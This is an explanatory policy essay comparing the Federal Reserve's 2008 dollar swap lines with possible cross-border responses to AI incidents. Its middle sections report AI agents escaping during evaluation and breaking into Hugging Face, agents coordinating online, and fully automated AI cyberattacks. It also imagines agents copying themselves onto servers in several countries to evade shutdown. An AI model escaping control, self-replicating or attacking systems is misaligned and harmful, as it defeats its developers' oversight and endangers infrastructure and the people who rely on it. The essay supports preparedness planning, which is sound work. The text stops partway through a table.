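# What the central bank swap lines of 2008 can teach about responding to AI incidents across borders

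## The dollar shortage of 2008, the AI emergency and the argument that links them

In 2007 and 2008, many banks outside the United States ran short of US dollars, which their own central banks could not create. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, therefore lent dollars to those central banks through agreements called swap lines, and they passed the money on to the banks that needed it. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, this lending peaked at over $580 billion in December 2008, about a quarter of the Federal Reserve's total assets.

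Governments now also have to plan for AI emergencies that cross borders. A cyberattack carried out by an AI system on its own, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control, could affect several countries before officials in any of them understand it. The swap lines suggest that one way to prepare is to agree in advance who helps whom, with what, and on what terms. Whether they are a good model depends on the details, starting with what the banks lacked in 2008 and why.

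### Central banks and panics

A central bank is the public body in charge of a country's money or, in the euro area, the money several countries share. It also acts as a bank for ordinary banks. The European Central Bank (ECB), which manages the euro, explains in *What is a central bank?* (2015) that a bank must offer collateral to borrow from its central bank. Collateral is an asset, such as a government bond, that guarantees repayment.

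Banks sometimes need such loans because they lend for years with money that their own creditors can take back at short notice. A bank can therefore be solvent, meaning it owns more than it owes, but illiquid, meaning it lacks the cash to make payments when they fall due. For example, a bank with $95 billion of loans, $5 billion of cash and $90 billion of debts is solvent, with $10 billion to spare. If its creditors want $20 billion on Monday, it is also illiquid and has to raise $15 billion by selling loans. In a panic, this lack of cash can threaten its solvency too. If buyers pay only 60 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell $25 billion of loans to raise the $15 billion, and the $10 billion loss wipes out its whole cushion.

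A lender of last resort is an authority that tries to stop a panic by lending to sound borrowers who cannot get cash elsewhere. But if a bank is insolvent, somebody has to bear the loss, and under the standard theory that falls to governments and their taxpayers.

In *Lombard Street* (1873), the English journalist Walter Bagehot set out the classic rule for how the Bank of England should act in a panic. It should lend only at a very high interest rate, so that people who don't need the money stay away. At that rate, it should lend as much as the public asks for, against all good security.

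Bagehot thought it dangerous to refuse a sound borrower because news of the refusal would spread: "in half an hour it will be carried on all sides". His main example was 1866, when the London firm of Overend and Gurney failed. The Bank of England had £5.8 million in reserve just before the failure. Over the next few days it lent £13 million of new money, its reserve fell to nothing, and the government had to help. Bagehot denied that the Bank could have saved itself by refusing to lend, since the other banks would then have withdrawn their deposits from it. He also complained that the Bank had never formally accepted the duty to lend, so nobody could know before the next panic how much help to expect.

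### Why European banks needed dollars

All this works in a central bank's own currency, which it can create. McGuire and von Peter (2009) point out in *The US dollar shortage in global banking* that a bank with debts in a foreign currency may have to find the money abroad. The historian Harold James writes in the World Economic Forum's *International cooperation and central banks* that in 2008 European banks could go to the ECB for euros but not for dollars, which only the Federal Reserve could supply in the panic.

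European banks came to need so many dollars because many of the foreign assets they bought before the crisis were in dollars, including securities built out of American mortgages. Between the end of 2000 and mid-2007, the foreign claims of the world's internationally active banks grew from $11 trillion to $31 trillion. European banks stood out, with the foreign claims of Swiss banks rising from about five times Switzerland's annual output to as much as eight times. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu (2011), in *Central Bank Dollar Swap Lines and Overseas Dollar Funding Costs*, trace part of the growth to European rules that measured a bank's capital against the riskiness of its assets, which let banks pile up securities with high credit ratings.

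An American bank can fund dollar assets partly with the savings of American households. European banks had no such base of dollar deposits. A German bank that wanted $100 million of American mortgage bonds could collect euros from savers at home and sell them outright for dollars, but then it would lose money if the dollar fell. So it would typically use a foreign exchange swap, an ordinary market contract in which it trades euros for dollars today and fixes the price at which it will trade them back. This removes the currency risk, but the bank has to keep renewing the contract because the bonds run for years and the swaps are much shorter. In 2007, contracts of under seven days made up 78% of trading in foreign exchange swaps.

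Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu put the dollar exposures on the books of euro-area, British and Swiss banks at more than $8 trillion in 2008, with short-term sources funding $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion of that. The second number needs some care. It matches an estimate by McGuire and von Peter for mid-2007, a year before the worst of the crisis, and theirs is a lower bound. They could not see when the banks' debts fell due, so they used the type of lender as a stand-in:

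- Lower bound = dollar claims on non-banks − dollar liabilities to non-banks
- Upper bound = dollar claims on non-banks

The lower bound assumes that money from non-banks, such as company deposits, would stay as long as the investments it paid for. The upper bound, roughly $6.5 trillion, assumes that all of it could leave at short notice. Money market funds, which pool investors' cash and lend it out for short periods, had about $1 trillion with European banks. Counting only that part of the non-bank money as short-term gives a middle estimate of $2.1–2.3 trillion for the gap. This may be the better guide to what the banks faced, since those funds did pull back in September 2008.

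Before the crisis, European banks had covered the gap with about $400 billion from other banks, $380 billion from central banks that kept dollar reserves with them, and $800 billion through swaps. (The three add up to more than the lower bound; McGuire and von Peter stress that their figures are at best estimates.) Each source then weakened. Lending between banks seized up from August 2007, and dollars became more expensive in the swap market. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, investors rushed to withdraw cash from money market funds, which stopped buying the banks' debt. Central banks around the world cut their deposits with commercial banks by $257 billion between mid-2007 and the end of 2008, some reportedly to help their own banks find dollars.

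The European banks also could not easily reduce their need for dollars, because they could not sell the mortgage products without large losses and customers were drawing on credit that the banks had promised them earlier. Their dollar claims rose by $235 billion between the second quarter of 2007 and the third quarter of 2008.

The shortage showed up in a price. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu compare the cost of borrowing euros and swapping them into dollars with the cost of borrowing dollars directly:

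basis = (F/S) × (1 + euro interest rate) − (1 + dollar interest rate)

Here S is today's price of a euro in dollars and F is the price, fixed today, for exchanging the currencies back later. In normal times the basis sits near zero because, when a gap opens, traders borrow at the lower rate and lend at the higher one until it closes. In October 2008 the basis passed 400 basis points, or four percentage points, an extra cost of $4 million a year on every $100 million borrowed. The traders who would normally have closed the gap couldn't borrow enough dollars to do it. Overnight dollar loans in New York also cost more before 1 p.m., while European banks were still in the market, than in the afternoon, though some of that premium may have come from American banks building up a buffer each morning.

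The dollar shortage also did damage outside Europe. Banks that cannot renew their dollar loans have to sell dollar assets, and these forced sales lower prices for everyone who owns similar assets, including Americans. Spillback is harm that returns to the country where it began or to one that could have prevented it.

### What makes an AI incident spread

McGuire and von Peter observed that the crisis spread through the balance sheets of international banks, largely regardless of national borders. AI incidents spread through different channels.

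An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts events that lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act has a similar list, and both leave out near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes them. California's law on frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) mostly requires harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe. The wider definition makes more sense for emergency planning,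 because a developer may notice that somebody has stolen its model but never see the damage, which happens on other people's computers.

Most AI incidents stay local, as when a chatbot gives one patient bad medical advice. A fast-spreading incident is one that can reach several countries before officials in any of them have established what is happening, and four things make that possible.

When millions of people use the same model, they share its faults from the first day. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. The total rates as a severe harm, even though any single image might rate as a moderate one. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model across many separate deployments counts as one incident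 or many.

AI incidents can also cross borders through copying. A model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) concludes that an incident with many running copies of an AI system would almost certainly cross borders.

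Shared software matters because one flaw in it can expose thousands of organisations. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the time between the publication of a flaw and its mass exploitation had fallen from weeks to days. In one case attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software about 48 hours after the flaw became public. Defenders get no warning when attackers exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first tool for exploiting such a flaw that the company believes somebody built with AI. The attacker meant to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the tool first.

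Attacks that use AI can also move very fast. In November 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that the attackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* places the target in France and quotes Google on a shift "towards intrusions occurring at machine speed". A month later, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) described an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker took three servers within 13 minutes, although an attack on three servers is not an international emergency. By comparison, central banks had about four months between the first strains in dollar lending in August 2007 and the opening of the first swap lines that December.

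### Three test cases

Three hypothetical emergencies will help to keep the comparison concrete. Each has some basis in real events, and each goes well beyond them.

**The software attack.** Criminals set an AI system to work on a program that hospitals, power companies and tax offices use in dozens of countries. The system finds a flaw that the program's maker doesn't know about and breaks into one network after another, with no human choosing the targets. The maker is in one country, the criminals are probably in another, and the victims are in many. Of the three scenarios, this is the closest to happening. Besides the attacks that Google and Microsoft described, Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure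 Operators* (2026), four of the five succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.

In the AI emergency, a developer loses control of a group of AI agents. They copy themselves onto rented servers in several countries and keep running. A government can order the machines on its own territory switched off, but the copies elsewhere carry on and can start new ones.

Part of this has already happened. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. The company caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and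 hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that they had escaped while OpenAI was evaluating them. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) adds that in at least one case that summer, runaway agents coordinated with one another on the internet. The hypothetical version is worse because the agents survive the first attempt to stop them and are in several jurisdictions at once.

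A funding run could start if many banks and investment funds let AI systems manage their short-term lending. The systems might all read the same bad signal in the same way and stop renewing loans. Within minutes, sound institutions in several countries would be unable to pay what they owe that day. This would repeat 2008 at a much higher speed, and an ordinary swap line might be part of the answer.

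The evidence for the funding run is thinner than for the other two cases. But in lecture slides on AI and finance, the economist Danielsson (2026) describes a related danger, a cyberattack that hits when markets are already under stress. Such an attack would be a costly nuisance on a calm day, but on October 1, 2008 it would have made the crisis worse, because banks unsure of being paid would have hoarded cash and the officials who had to respond were already in emergency meetings about something else. The three cases could therefore happen together, with the software attack setting off the funding run.

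### The argument in five premises

No published work appears to compare the swap lines with the response to AI incidents, but related work borrows from other fields. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, and proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file their plans for particular scenarios before a crisis. Gomez and colleagues derive criteria from the rules for reporting emergencies in public health, finance and aviation, and test them on ten AI incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists its lack of discussion of international coordination among its main limitations. These proposals deal mostly with plans and warnings. The swap lines went further, because one authority gave another a resource that the recipient could not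 make for itself.

The argument for copying the swap lines is that they worked in 2008 because certain conditions held, that the same conditions hold for AI incidents, and that a similar arrangement should therefore work again. This analogy needs five premises.

1. States have something useful to lend one another in an AI emergency.
2. States can recognise, in time, that they face the same emergency.
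3. The state that lends gains by helping.
4. Someone has the authority to act.
5. Arrangements made beforehand hold under pressure.

If all five are true, a network of agreements like the swap lines would suit AI incidents.

Each premise can fail in two ways. The record of 2008 may be less favourable than the swap lines' reputation suggests, or AI may have no counterpart to whatever made them work. Some failures would be more serious than others. A legislature can create authority where none exists, and states can practise an agreement until they trust it, but an agreement to lend is useless if a state has nothing to lend that another could use.

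## How a swap line worked and what the lines achieved

Through a swap line, the source central bank, here the Federal Reserve, lends the currency it issues to a recipient central bank, which then lends it to banks in its own territory.

### One loan, step by step

Suppose that in the autumn of 2008 the ECB wants $10 billion for 84 days, and a euro costs $1.40. As Fleming and Klagge (2010) explain in *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines*, the ECB sells euros to the Federal Reserve for dollars and, at the same moment, agrees to buy them back on a fixed date at the same price. Wiggins and Metrick (2015), in *The Federal Reserve's Financial Crisis Response C*, trace the accounts through which the money moved. Put together, the loan goes like this:

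1. The ECB invites euro-area banks to bid for dollars and tells them what collateral it accepts. The bids come to $10 billion.
2. The Federal Reserve credits $10 billion to the ECB's account in New York. The ECB credits €7.143 billion ($10 billion ÷ 1.40) to an account that it keeps for the Federal Reserve.
3. The dollars move from the ECB's account to accounts that the winning banks use in New York.
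4. After 84 days the banks repay the ECB, with interest at 3% a year.
5. The ECB pays the Federal Reserve $10.07 billion and takes back its €7.143 billion.

The 3% is the overnight index swap (OIS) rate, here 2%, plus one percentage point. The OIS rate is roughly the average overnight interest rate that traders expect over the life of the loan. The interest is $10 billion × 0.03 × 84/360, or $70 million, because dollar money markets use a 360-day year.

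The exchange rate on day 84 does not change what either central bank owes. If the euro has fallen to $1.20, the €7.143 billion are worth only $8.57 billion in the market, but the ECB still pays $10.07 billion to get them back. If the euro has risen to $1.60, the same euros are worth $11.43 billion, but the Federal Reserve still returns them for $10.07 billion.

In the meantime the Federal Reserve leaves the euros where they are and pays no interest on them, because lending them out would change the amount of money in the euro area, which is the ECB's job to control. The ECB makes no profit, because it passes on all the interest it collects. According to *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018), the ECB wanted this arrangement because, early in the crisis, it preferred to look like a mere channel for an American effort to fix an American problem.

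### Who carried the risk

Suppose one of the borrowing banks fails on day 50. The Federal Reserve has no contract with that bank, and the ECB still owes the Federal Reserve $10.07 billion on day 84. The ECB can sell the failed bank's collateral, but if the collateral is in euros, it then has to buy dollars at the market exchange rate.

The ECB protected itself with haircuts, which are deductions from the value of the collateral. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu report in *Central Bank Dollar Swap Lines and Overseas Dollar Funding Costs* that on 84-day dollar loans the ECB took an extra 20% off collateral in other currencies, on top of the usual deduction for the type of asset. A bank could borrow 76% of the market value of some government bonds, so it needed about $132 million of those bonds to borrow $100 million.

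The Federal Reserve could lose money only if the ECB itself failed to pay. The Fed would then be left with €7.143 billion, which might by then be worth less than $10 billion. Sheets and his co-authors, who held senior posts at the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury, put this risk at essentially zero. Every recipient did meet its obligations in full, according to the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines*.

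Officials considered having the Federal Reserve lend directly to foreign banks, against collateral that foreign central banks held for it. The Fed would have had to judge the health of banks it hardly knew and the value of assets it had never handled, and it would have borne any loss. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke argued in November 2008 that a bank's home central bank was the best judge of the bank's strength, its need for dollars and its collateral. The swap line also had a presentational advantage. A passage from the December 2007 deliberations, which Wiggins and Metrick quote, describes it as a way to help "without ourselves providing funding to banks overseas".

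The Federal Reserve kept a good deal of control. It could refuse any draw, even after it had lifted the limits on the largest lines. It agreed the interest rate with the recipients and expected them to distribute the dollars openly, through some kind of market process. On the four lines it opened with the central banks of emerging economies in October 2008, a subcommittee that included the chairman had to approve every draw. If one of those central banks defaulted, the Federal Reserve could also seize that bank's assets in New York.

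The auctions required close coordination. On a typical Monday, the Federal Reserve closed the bidding in its domestic auction at 12:30 p.m. and sent the overnight index swap rate to four foreign central banks at 5 p.m. It held back its results until 10 a.m. on Tuesday, when the foreign auctions were over.

### Two other ways to lend dollars

That domestic auction was the Term Auction Facility, which the Federal Reserve announced on the same day as the first swap lines. It lent a fixed sum to sound banks in the United States, including the American branches of foreign banks. The highest bids won, and every winner paid the lowest successful rate. Carré and Le Maux (2018), in *The Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines and the European Central Bank*, point out that almost 65% of the money went to banks from outside the United States. So the Federal Reserve was also lending directly to foreign banks,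 and it carried the risk on those loans itself.

The swap lines were necessary mainly because many European banks had no eligible American branch or had their collateral in the wrong place. The Federal Reserve accepted some securities held in Europe, but it accepted bank loans and asset-backed securities only if they were in the United States. Even a bank with suitable bonds in Europe might have to transfer them between legal entities in its group, and some banks decided that the paperwork was not worth it.

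For banks that could borrow from both the Term Auction Facility and the ECB, the choice depended on price and haircuts. In May 2009 the Term Auction Facility charged 0.25% and the ECB about 1.2%. But on 84-day loans against certain government bonds worth $100 million, the ECB lent $76 million and the Term Auction Facility only $64 million. A bank that needed the full $100 million had to borrow the rest in the market, where it might pay much more. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu calculated that the ECB was the better deal only for a bank whose market rate was at least a little over 6%.

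Carré and Le Maux find this pricing inconsistent. A central bank is a safer borrower than a commercial bank and pledges a safer asset, yet from October 2008 the swap lines cost about one percentage point more. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu defend the premium as a way to make banks return to private lenders once markets recovered. Sheets and colleagues add that the premium also had a political motive, because it was attractive to say that foreigners paid more.

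An IMF loan works differently. The International Monetary Fund lends to member countries in financial trouble, usually on condition that they change their economic policies, and it can lend only what its members have made available. When the crisis began, it had about $250 billion, less than the ECB alone eventually drew from the Federal Reserve. It also had no fast loan suited to well-run economies. It created one in October 2008, after learning that the Federal Reserve was about to open lines to four emerging economies, but no country borrowed because countries disliked even its light conditions and feared the stigma of going to the IMF.

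Recipients could also have spent their own dollar reserves, but the euro area's foreign-currency reserves were only about $200 billion, and central banks keep much of their dollar reserves in US government bonds. If many of them had sold bonds at once, they might have disrupted another market, and they would only have moved existing dollars around, whereas a swap line adds new ones.

### From $24 billion to no limit

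The Federal Reserve built the network in steps, mostly in response to bad news. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu give the dates and amounts:

| Date | Change | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2007 | First lines: ECB $20 billion, Swiss National Bank $4 billion | $24 billion |
| March 11, 2008 | ECB raised to $30 billion, Switzerland to $6 billion | $36 billion |
| May 2 | ECB to $50 billion, Switzerland to $12 billion | $62 billion |
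| July 30 | ECB to $55 billion | $67 billion |
| September 18 | ECB to $110 billion, Switzerland to $27 billion; new lines for Japan ($60 billion), the United Kingdom ($40 billion) and Canada ($10 billion) | $247 billion |
| September 24 | New lines for Australia and Sweden ($10 billion each), Denmark and Norway ($5 billion each) | $277 billion |
| September 26 | ECB to $120 billion, Switzerland to $30 billion | $290 billion |
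| September 29 | All nine lines at least doubled | $620 billion |
| October 13–14 | Limits lifted for the ECB, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan | No fixed total |
| October 28–29 | New lines for New Zealand ($15 billion), Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore ($30 billion each) | No fixed total |

The early lines were too small. Demand eased at the start of 2008, and the ECB paused its dollar auctions. It resumed them after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed in March. By August, according to Carré and Le Maux, euro-area banks were bidding for 4.5 times as many dollars as the ECB offered.

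That number overstates the shortage somewhat. The ECB charged every bidder the rate from the American auction and, when bids exceeded the supply, gave each bank a share in proportion to its bid. A bank that wanted $1 billion and expected to get a quarter of its bid had good reason to ask for $4 billion. The ECB told Federal Reserve officials that it was worried about such a bidding spiral.

Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, and within two weeks the Federal Reserve had raised the total size of its swap lines from $67 billion to $620 billion. On September 29 Bill Dudley, who ran the Fed's market operations, told the policy committee, "Obviously, things are breaking, even with all the tools that we've rolled out."

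For a few days in early October, overnight dollars were extremely expensive in Europe. Carré and Le Maux calculate that on October 8 the ECB paid the Federal Reserve almost 12% for dollars it lent on at 9.5%, and conclude that it was lending at a loss. This is hard to reconcile with Fleming and Klagge's account, in which a recipient central bank paid the Federal Reserve exactly the interest it had earned by lending the dollars. If each borrowing bank paid the rate it bid, 9.5% may have been the lowest successful bid and 12% the average.

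On October 13 the Federal Reserve and its partners stopped rationing dollars. The ECB, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank began lending banks as many dollars as they had collateral for, at a fixed interest rate of about one percentage point over the OIS rate. The Bank of Japan soon joined them.

The Federal Reserve could not easily have lent dollars on this scale a few months earlier. When it lends new dollars, they end up as reserves in the banking system, and too many reserves push the overnight interest rate below its target. At first it offset the swaps by reducing its holdings of US Treasury bills, but it would have run out of them. In early October Congress allowed it to pay interest on banks' reserves. Banks then had less reason to lend at rates below what the Federal Reserve paid them, so it could create far more dollars and still control the overnight rate.

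Lending rose from $62 billion in mid-September to $500 billion by the end of October. Two auctions of 84-day loans, on November 6 and December 4, added $129 billion and $114 billion as banks stocked up on dollars for the end of the year. Lending peaked in December at $583 billion, according to Wiggins and Metrick. The ECB accounted for more than $310 billion of this and the Bank of Japan for more than $125 billion. Canada, New Zealand, Brazil and Singapore never drew on their lines.

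Wiggins and Metrick also give a much larger total of about $10 trillion lent over the life of the program, which counts every renewal as a new loan. A bank that keeps renewing a $1 billion overnight loan for 100 days adds $100 billion to this total, although it never owes more than $1 billion. The peak amount outstanding is therefore a better measure of how much help was needed.

The loans then shrank almost as fast as they had grown. At the height of the crisis, dollars were much cheaper through the swap lines than in the market. As markets recovered, the extra percentage point made the swap lines expensive, and banks stopped using them. By October 2009 less than $35 billion was outstanding. The lines closed on February 1, 2010, and the last loan fell due 11 days later.

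Although the first swap lines had been running for nine months when Lehman failed, central banks took another four weeks to move to unlimited lending. That was quick by central bank standards, but the software attack described earlier could do most of its damage in that time.

### What the lines did to the price of dollars

If the lines worked, they should have lowered the foreign exchange basis, the extra cost of getting dollars by way of euros. Suppose a euro costs $1.40 today and $1.44 for delivery in a year, and interest rates are 5% in euros and 4% in dollars. A bank borrows €100 million, exchanges it for $140 million, and agrees today to buy the euros it will need for repayment at $1.44 each. In a year it owes €105 million, which costs it $151.2 million. It has paid 8% for its dollars, compared with 4% if it had borrowed them directly. The basis is the difference, four percentage points,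 which is about its level in October 2008.

A simpler measure is to compare what American and foreign banks paid to borrow dollars. Libor was a benchmark interest rate based on what a panel of 16 large banks said they would have to pay to borrow from one another. Fleming and Klagge took the average dollar rate of the panel's 13 foreign banks and subtracted that of its three American banks. The gap was about zero until August 2007, when it widened. It closed for several months after the first swap auctions, reopened in April 2008 when the ECB was short of dollars to lend, and reached a record after Lehman failed. The announcement of unlimited lines in mid-October seems to have had little effect on the gap. It began to narrow in early November, once the new auctions had lent banks much more money.

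This fits the idea that the effect came from the loans themselves, but it is weak evidence because so much else was happening at the time. Researchers have therefore tried event studies, which look at how a market price moves around the date of an announcement or an auction. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu review several, most of which use the gap between three-month Libor and the OIS rate. That gap widens when banks are afraid to lend to each other for longer than a night.

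Taylor and Williams studied the first seven months of the crisis and found that the Term Auction Facility had no effect on this gap. But their method made an effect hard to find, because they tested whether the gap was unusually low on auction days. If an auction lowered the gap permanently, the gap would be just as low on the days that followed. They also left out the announcements. McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang looked at daily changes in the gap, included announcements, and found significant reductions. News about the swap lines had a larger effect than news about the domestic auctions.

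Baba and Packer tested how dollar auctions by the ECB and the Swiss and British central banks affected the basis for three currencies against the dollar. The auctions mainly made the basis less volatile before Lehman failed, and also lowered it afterwards. This is roughly what one would expect if the early lines were too small. Allen and Moessner, cited by Sheets and colleagues, likewise found that the cost of dollars fell substantially only after the limits on the lines were removed.

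An event study needs a date on which little else happened, and October 2008 had none, which weakens all these studies. Baba and Packer note that the unlimited lines came just after governments had taken many other steps to make banks safer. Traders and bank treasurers also attributed the recovery to foreign banks writing down their American assets, which left them less to finance, and to large American banks becoming more willing to lend. The studies also measure reactions over days, so they don't show how long the effects lasted.

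The evidence is weakest for the emerging economies. Aizenman and Pasricha found that the cost of insuring against default by Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore fell when their swap lines were announced. But it also fell for other emerging economies, and for most of them the decline had started earlier. The four currencies rose after the announcements but later lost those gains.

South Korea is a better comparison, because its central bank lent dollars from two sources. Baba and Shim found that loans financed from the swap line eased the strain in its currency market, while loans from its own reserves did not. They argue that investors could see that lending from the reserves left South Korea with less to cover its short-term foreign debts, whereas the swap line provided dollars on top of the reserves.

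### A ceiling on the price

In *Central Bank Swap Lines*, Bahaj and Reis (2021) consider it hopeless to separate cause from effect in 2007–2009. They start instead with a theoretical proof that an open swap line limits how high the basis can go.

Take the numbers from before, where the basis is four percentage points. The swap line charges 5%, one point more than the dollar interest rate. The ECB's policy rate is 5%, and it pays banks 4.5% on deposits. A bank can now do the following:

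- It borrows $140 million through the swap line and will owe $147 million in a year. (Real loans were much shorter, but a full year keeps the arithmetic simple.)
- It buys €100 million and deposits the euros at the ECB, where they grow to €104.5 million.
- It sells those euros in advance at $1.44, for $150.5 million.

The bank makes about $3.5 million at almost no risk. Other banks will do the same, and as they all buy euros today and sell them for later delivery, F falls relative to S. If S stays at $1.40, the profit disappears when F reaches about $1.407, and at that point the basis is 1.5 points. In general:

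basis ≤ (swap line rate − dollar OIS rate) + (recipient's policy rate − recipient's deposit rate)

In the example, the ceiling is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. It holds only while the recipient central bank is taking bids, only for banks with enough collateral, and only if the line has no tight limit. It can also help banks that never borrow through the swap line, because they can threaten to go to the central bank if a dealer quotes them a very high price for dollars.

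Bahaj and Reis then looked for a change in the ceiling that had little to do with market conditions in the week it was announced. The Federal Reserve had reopened its lines to the major central banks in May 2010, and on November 30, 2011, it announced a cut in the extra charge from 1 percentage point to 0.5. Europe was in a debt crisis, so the cut was not random. But its timing resulted from long negotiations between central banks, the committee's transcripts contain no mention of the one-week basis, and the news surprised markets.

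They compared five currencies whose central banks had a line (the euro, pound, yen, Swiss franc and Canadian dollar) with five whose lines had lapsed in 2010 (the Australian and New Zealand dollars and the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish crowns). They used about 288,000 price quotes for one-week swaps, from the week before the announcement and from several days after the first cheaper loans. The average basis in the first group fell by 0.28 percentage points relative to the second. At the 90th percentile, among the banks facing the worst prices, it fell by 0.59 points. A lower ceiling should produce this pattern, since it matters most to banks whose prices were close to the old one.

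An effect of 0.59 points looks too large for a cut of 0.5 points. Bahaj and Reis suggest that the cut also reduced the stigma of using the line and let banks benefit from the central banks' easier collateral rules. The effect may also look larger because the basis rose in the comparison group that week, which widens the difference between the groups. The ECB's announcement of new long-term loans on December 8 could have contributed too, but when Bahaj and Reis drop the euro, the average effect is still 0.21 points. With European currencies alone, it is 0.12 points and no longer statistically significant, although the effect on the highest prices remains.

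Two further comparisons strengthen the evidence for the ceiling. Denmark keeps its crown tied to the euro but lost its swap line in 2010. From then until the end of 2015, excluding year ends, there were 23 trading days when the Danish basis was above where the ceiling would have been. The euro's basis exceeded its ceiling only around the end of 2011, when the ECB had paused its weekly auctions. And from 2016, when the basis began to jump at the end of each quarter, it exceeded the ceiling only between weekly auctions.

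There is good evidence that a swap line can hold down the cost of borrowing dollars, but it comes from calmer years than 2008. The argument that the lines did this in 2008 relies on the timing, the event studies and the fact that the same mechanism worked later.

Bahaj and Reis also found that the cut led European banks with access to the line to buy more American corporate bonds. They count this as a benefit, since companies can borrow more easily when banks don't fear running out of dollars. But a bank that buys more dollar assets because it trusts the swap line will also need more dollars in the next panic. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when one expects to be rescued. Sheets and colleagues think the extra charge limited it, because banks repaid so quickly in 2009. Quick repayment shows that banks didn't hold on to the loans, but it is little evidence of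 how much risk they took on afterwards.

### Banks that needed more than cash

A swap line provides only loans, and a loan can't make an insolvent bank solvent. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of debts, and its customers will never repay $15 billion of what they owe. Its assets are now worth $85 billion, less than its debts, so it is insolvent. If it borrows $20 billion from its central bank to pay off its most nervous creditors, it still owes $90 billion and is still $5 billion short. The remaining creditors may even be worse off, because the bank has pledged its best assets to the central bank.

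Fleming and Klagge write that the lines were not meant to support distressed banks, cover losses or add capital. In practice, shortages of cash and losses were hard to tell apart. Federal Reserve officials recognised in December 2007 that they were dealing with doubts about the value of banks' assets as well as a lack of cash. Cheaper dollars could keep a sound bank from becoming insolvent through forced sales of its assets, but could not restore money a bank had already lost on mortgages.

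Governments had to deal with those losses. On September 29, 2008, the day the Federal Reserve raised its lines to $620 billion, the United Kingdom nationalised the mortgage lender Bradford and Bingley, the Belgian-Dutch bank Fortis needed a bailout, and Iceland took control of its third-largest bank.

Lenders also kept distinguishing between strong and weak banks after dollars had become plentiful. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu used financial-strength ratings from Moody's to sort 43 large banks, nearly all European, and compared what they paid to borrow euros. The gap between what strong and weak banks paid was widest in late November 2008, six weeks after the limits came off the swap lines, and was still unusually wide in the third quarter of 2009.

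The Swiss National Bank went further than the other central banks. The Federal Reserve let it use large amounts of its swap dollars to buy assets from a commercial bank instead of lending against them. The Swiss National Bank still had to return the dollars on the agreed date, so any loss on the assets would fall on the Swiss side.

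## What one state could lend another in an AI emergency

The first premise is that states have something useful to lend one another in an AI emergency. This holds for the funding run, because central banks could lend cash through an ordinary swap line. The software attack and the runaway agents are harder cases, because cash alone would not stop either of them.

### Why dollars were easy to lend

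Dollars had six properties that suited them to a swap line:

- Only the Federal Reserve could create them, so everybody knew whom to ask.
- It could create as many as it wanted, at almost no cost, by raising the balance of an account.
- They arrived as soon as it did so.
- They were certain to be useful. A bank that owes dollars can pay with any dollars, and nobody has to adapt them first.
- They came back in full. A bank that had spent the dollars it borrowed could return others, because one dollar is as good as another.
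- The lender took little risk, because it held the recipient's currency and the recipient central bank bore the loss if a commercial bank failed.

Nothing that a state could offer in an AI emergency fits the need as closely as dollars did in 2008, though even dollars had limits. The Federal Reserve could lend them without limit only once it was able to pay interest on reserves, and lending them could not rescue an insolvent bank.

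### Five things a state could offer

One state could lend another five main kinds of help. The first is computing capacity, meaning time on the specialised chips that run AI models. The second is access to a restricted frontier model, one that its developer has not released to the public, so that the borrowing state can find and repair flaws in software. The third is patches, which are changes to a program that remove flaws, along with threat data that helps defenders recognise an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers. The fourth is expert teams that investigate attacks and get systems running again. The fifth is evaluation tools, which are tests that measure what an AI model can do.

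| Resource | Issuer | Supply | Delivery | Usefulness | Return | Risk to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | One | Almost unlimited and free | Immediate | Certain | In full | Very low |
| Computing capacity | Several | Limited | Hours or days | Only where computing is scarce | The chips, but not the time | Fairly low |
| Access to a restricted model | One per model, with rivals | Limited by the developer's chips | Minutes, if the terms are ready | High for skilled users | Access ends, knowledge stays | High |
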